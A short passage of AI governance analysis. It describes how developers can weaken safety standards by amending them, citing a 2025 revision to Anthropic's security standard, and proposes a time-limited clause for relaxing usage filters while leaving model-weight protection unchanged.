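Developers can also lower a standard by amending the document instead of using an exception. In May 2025 Anthropic made what it called a minor revision, removing sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its existing security standard had to stop. It did not mention competitors in its account of the change. Safeguards on the use of a closed model are easier to restore than the protection of its weights, because the developer can switch a filter back on for every customer the same day. A clause could therefore let a developer relax its filters for a fixed period, after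 which it would have to justify the change again, while keeping the protection of weights unchanged.
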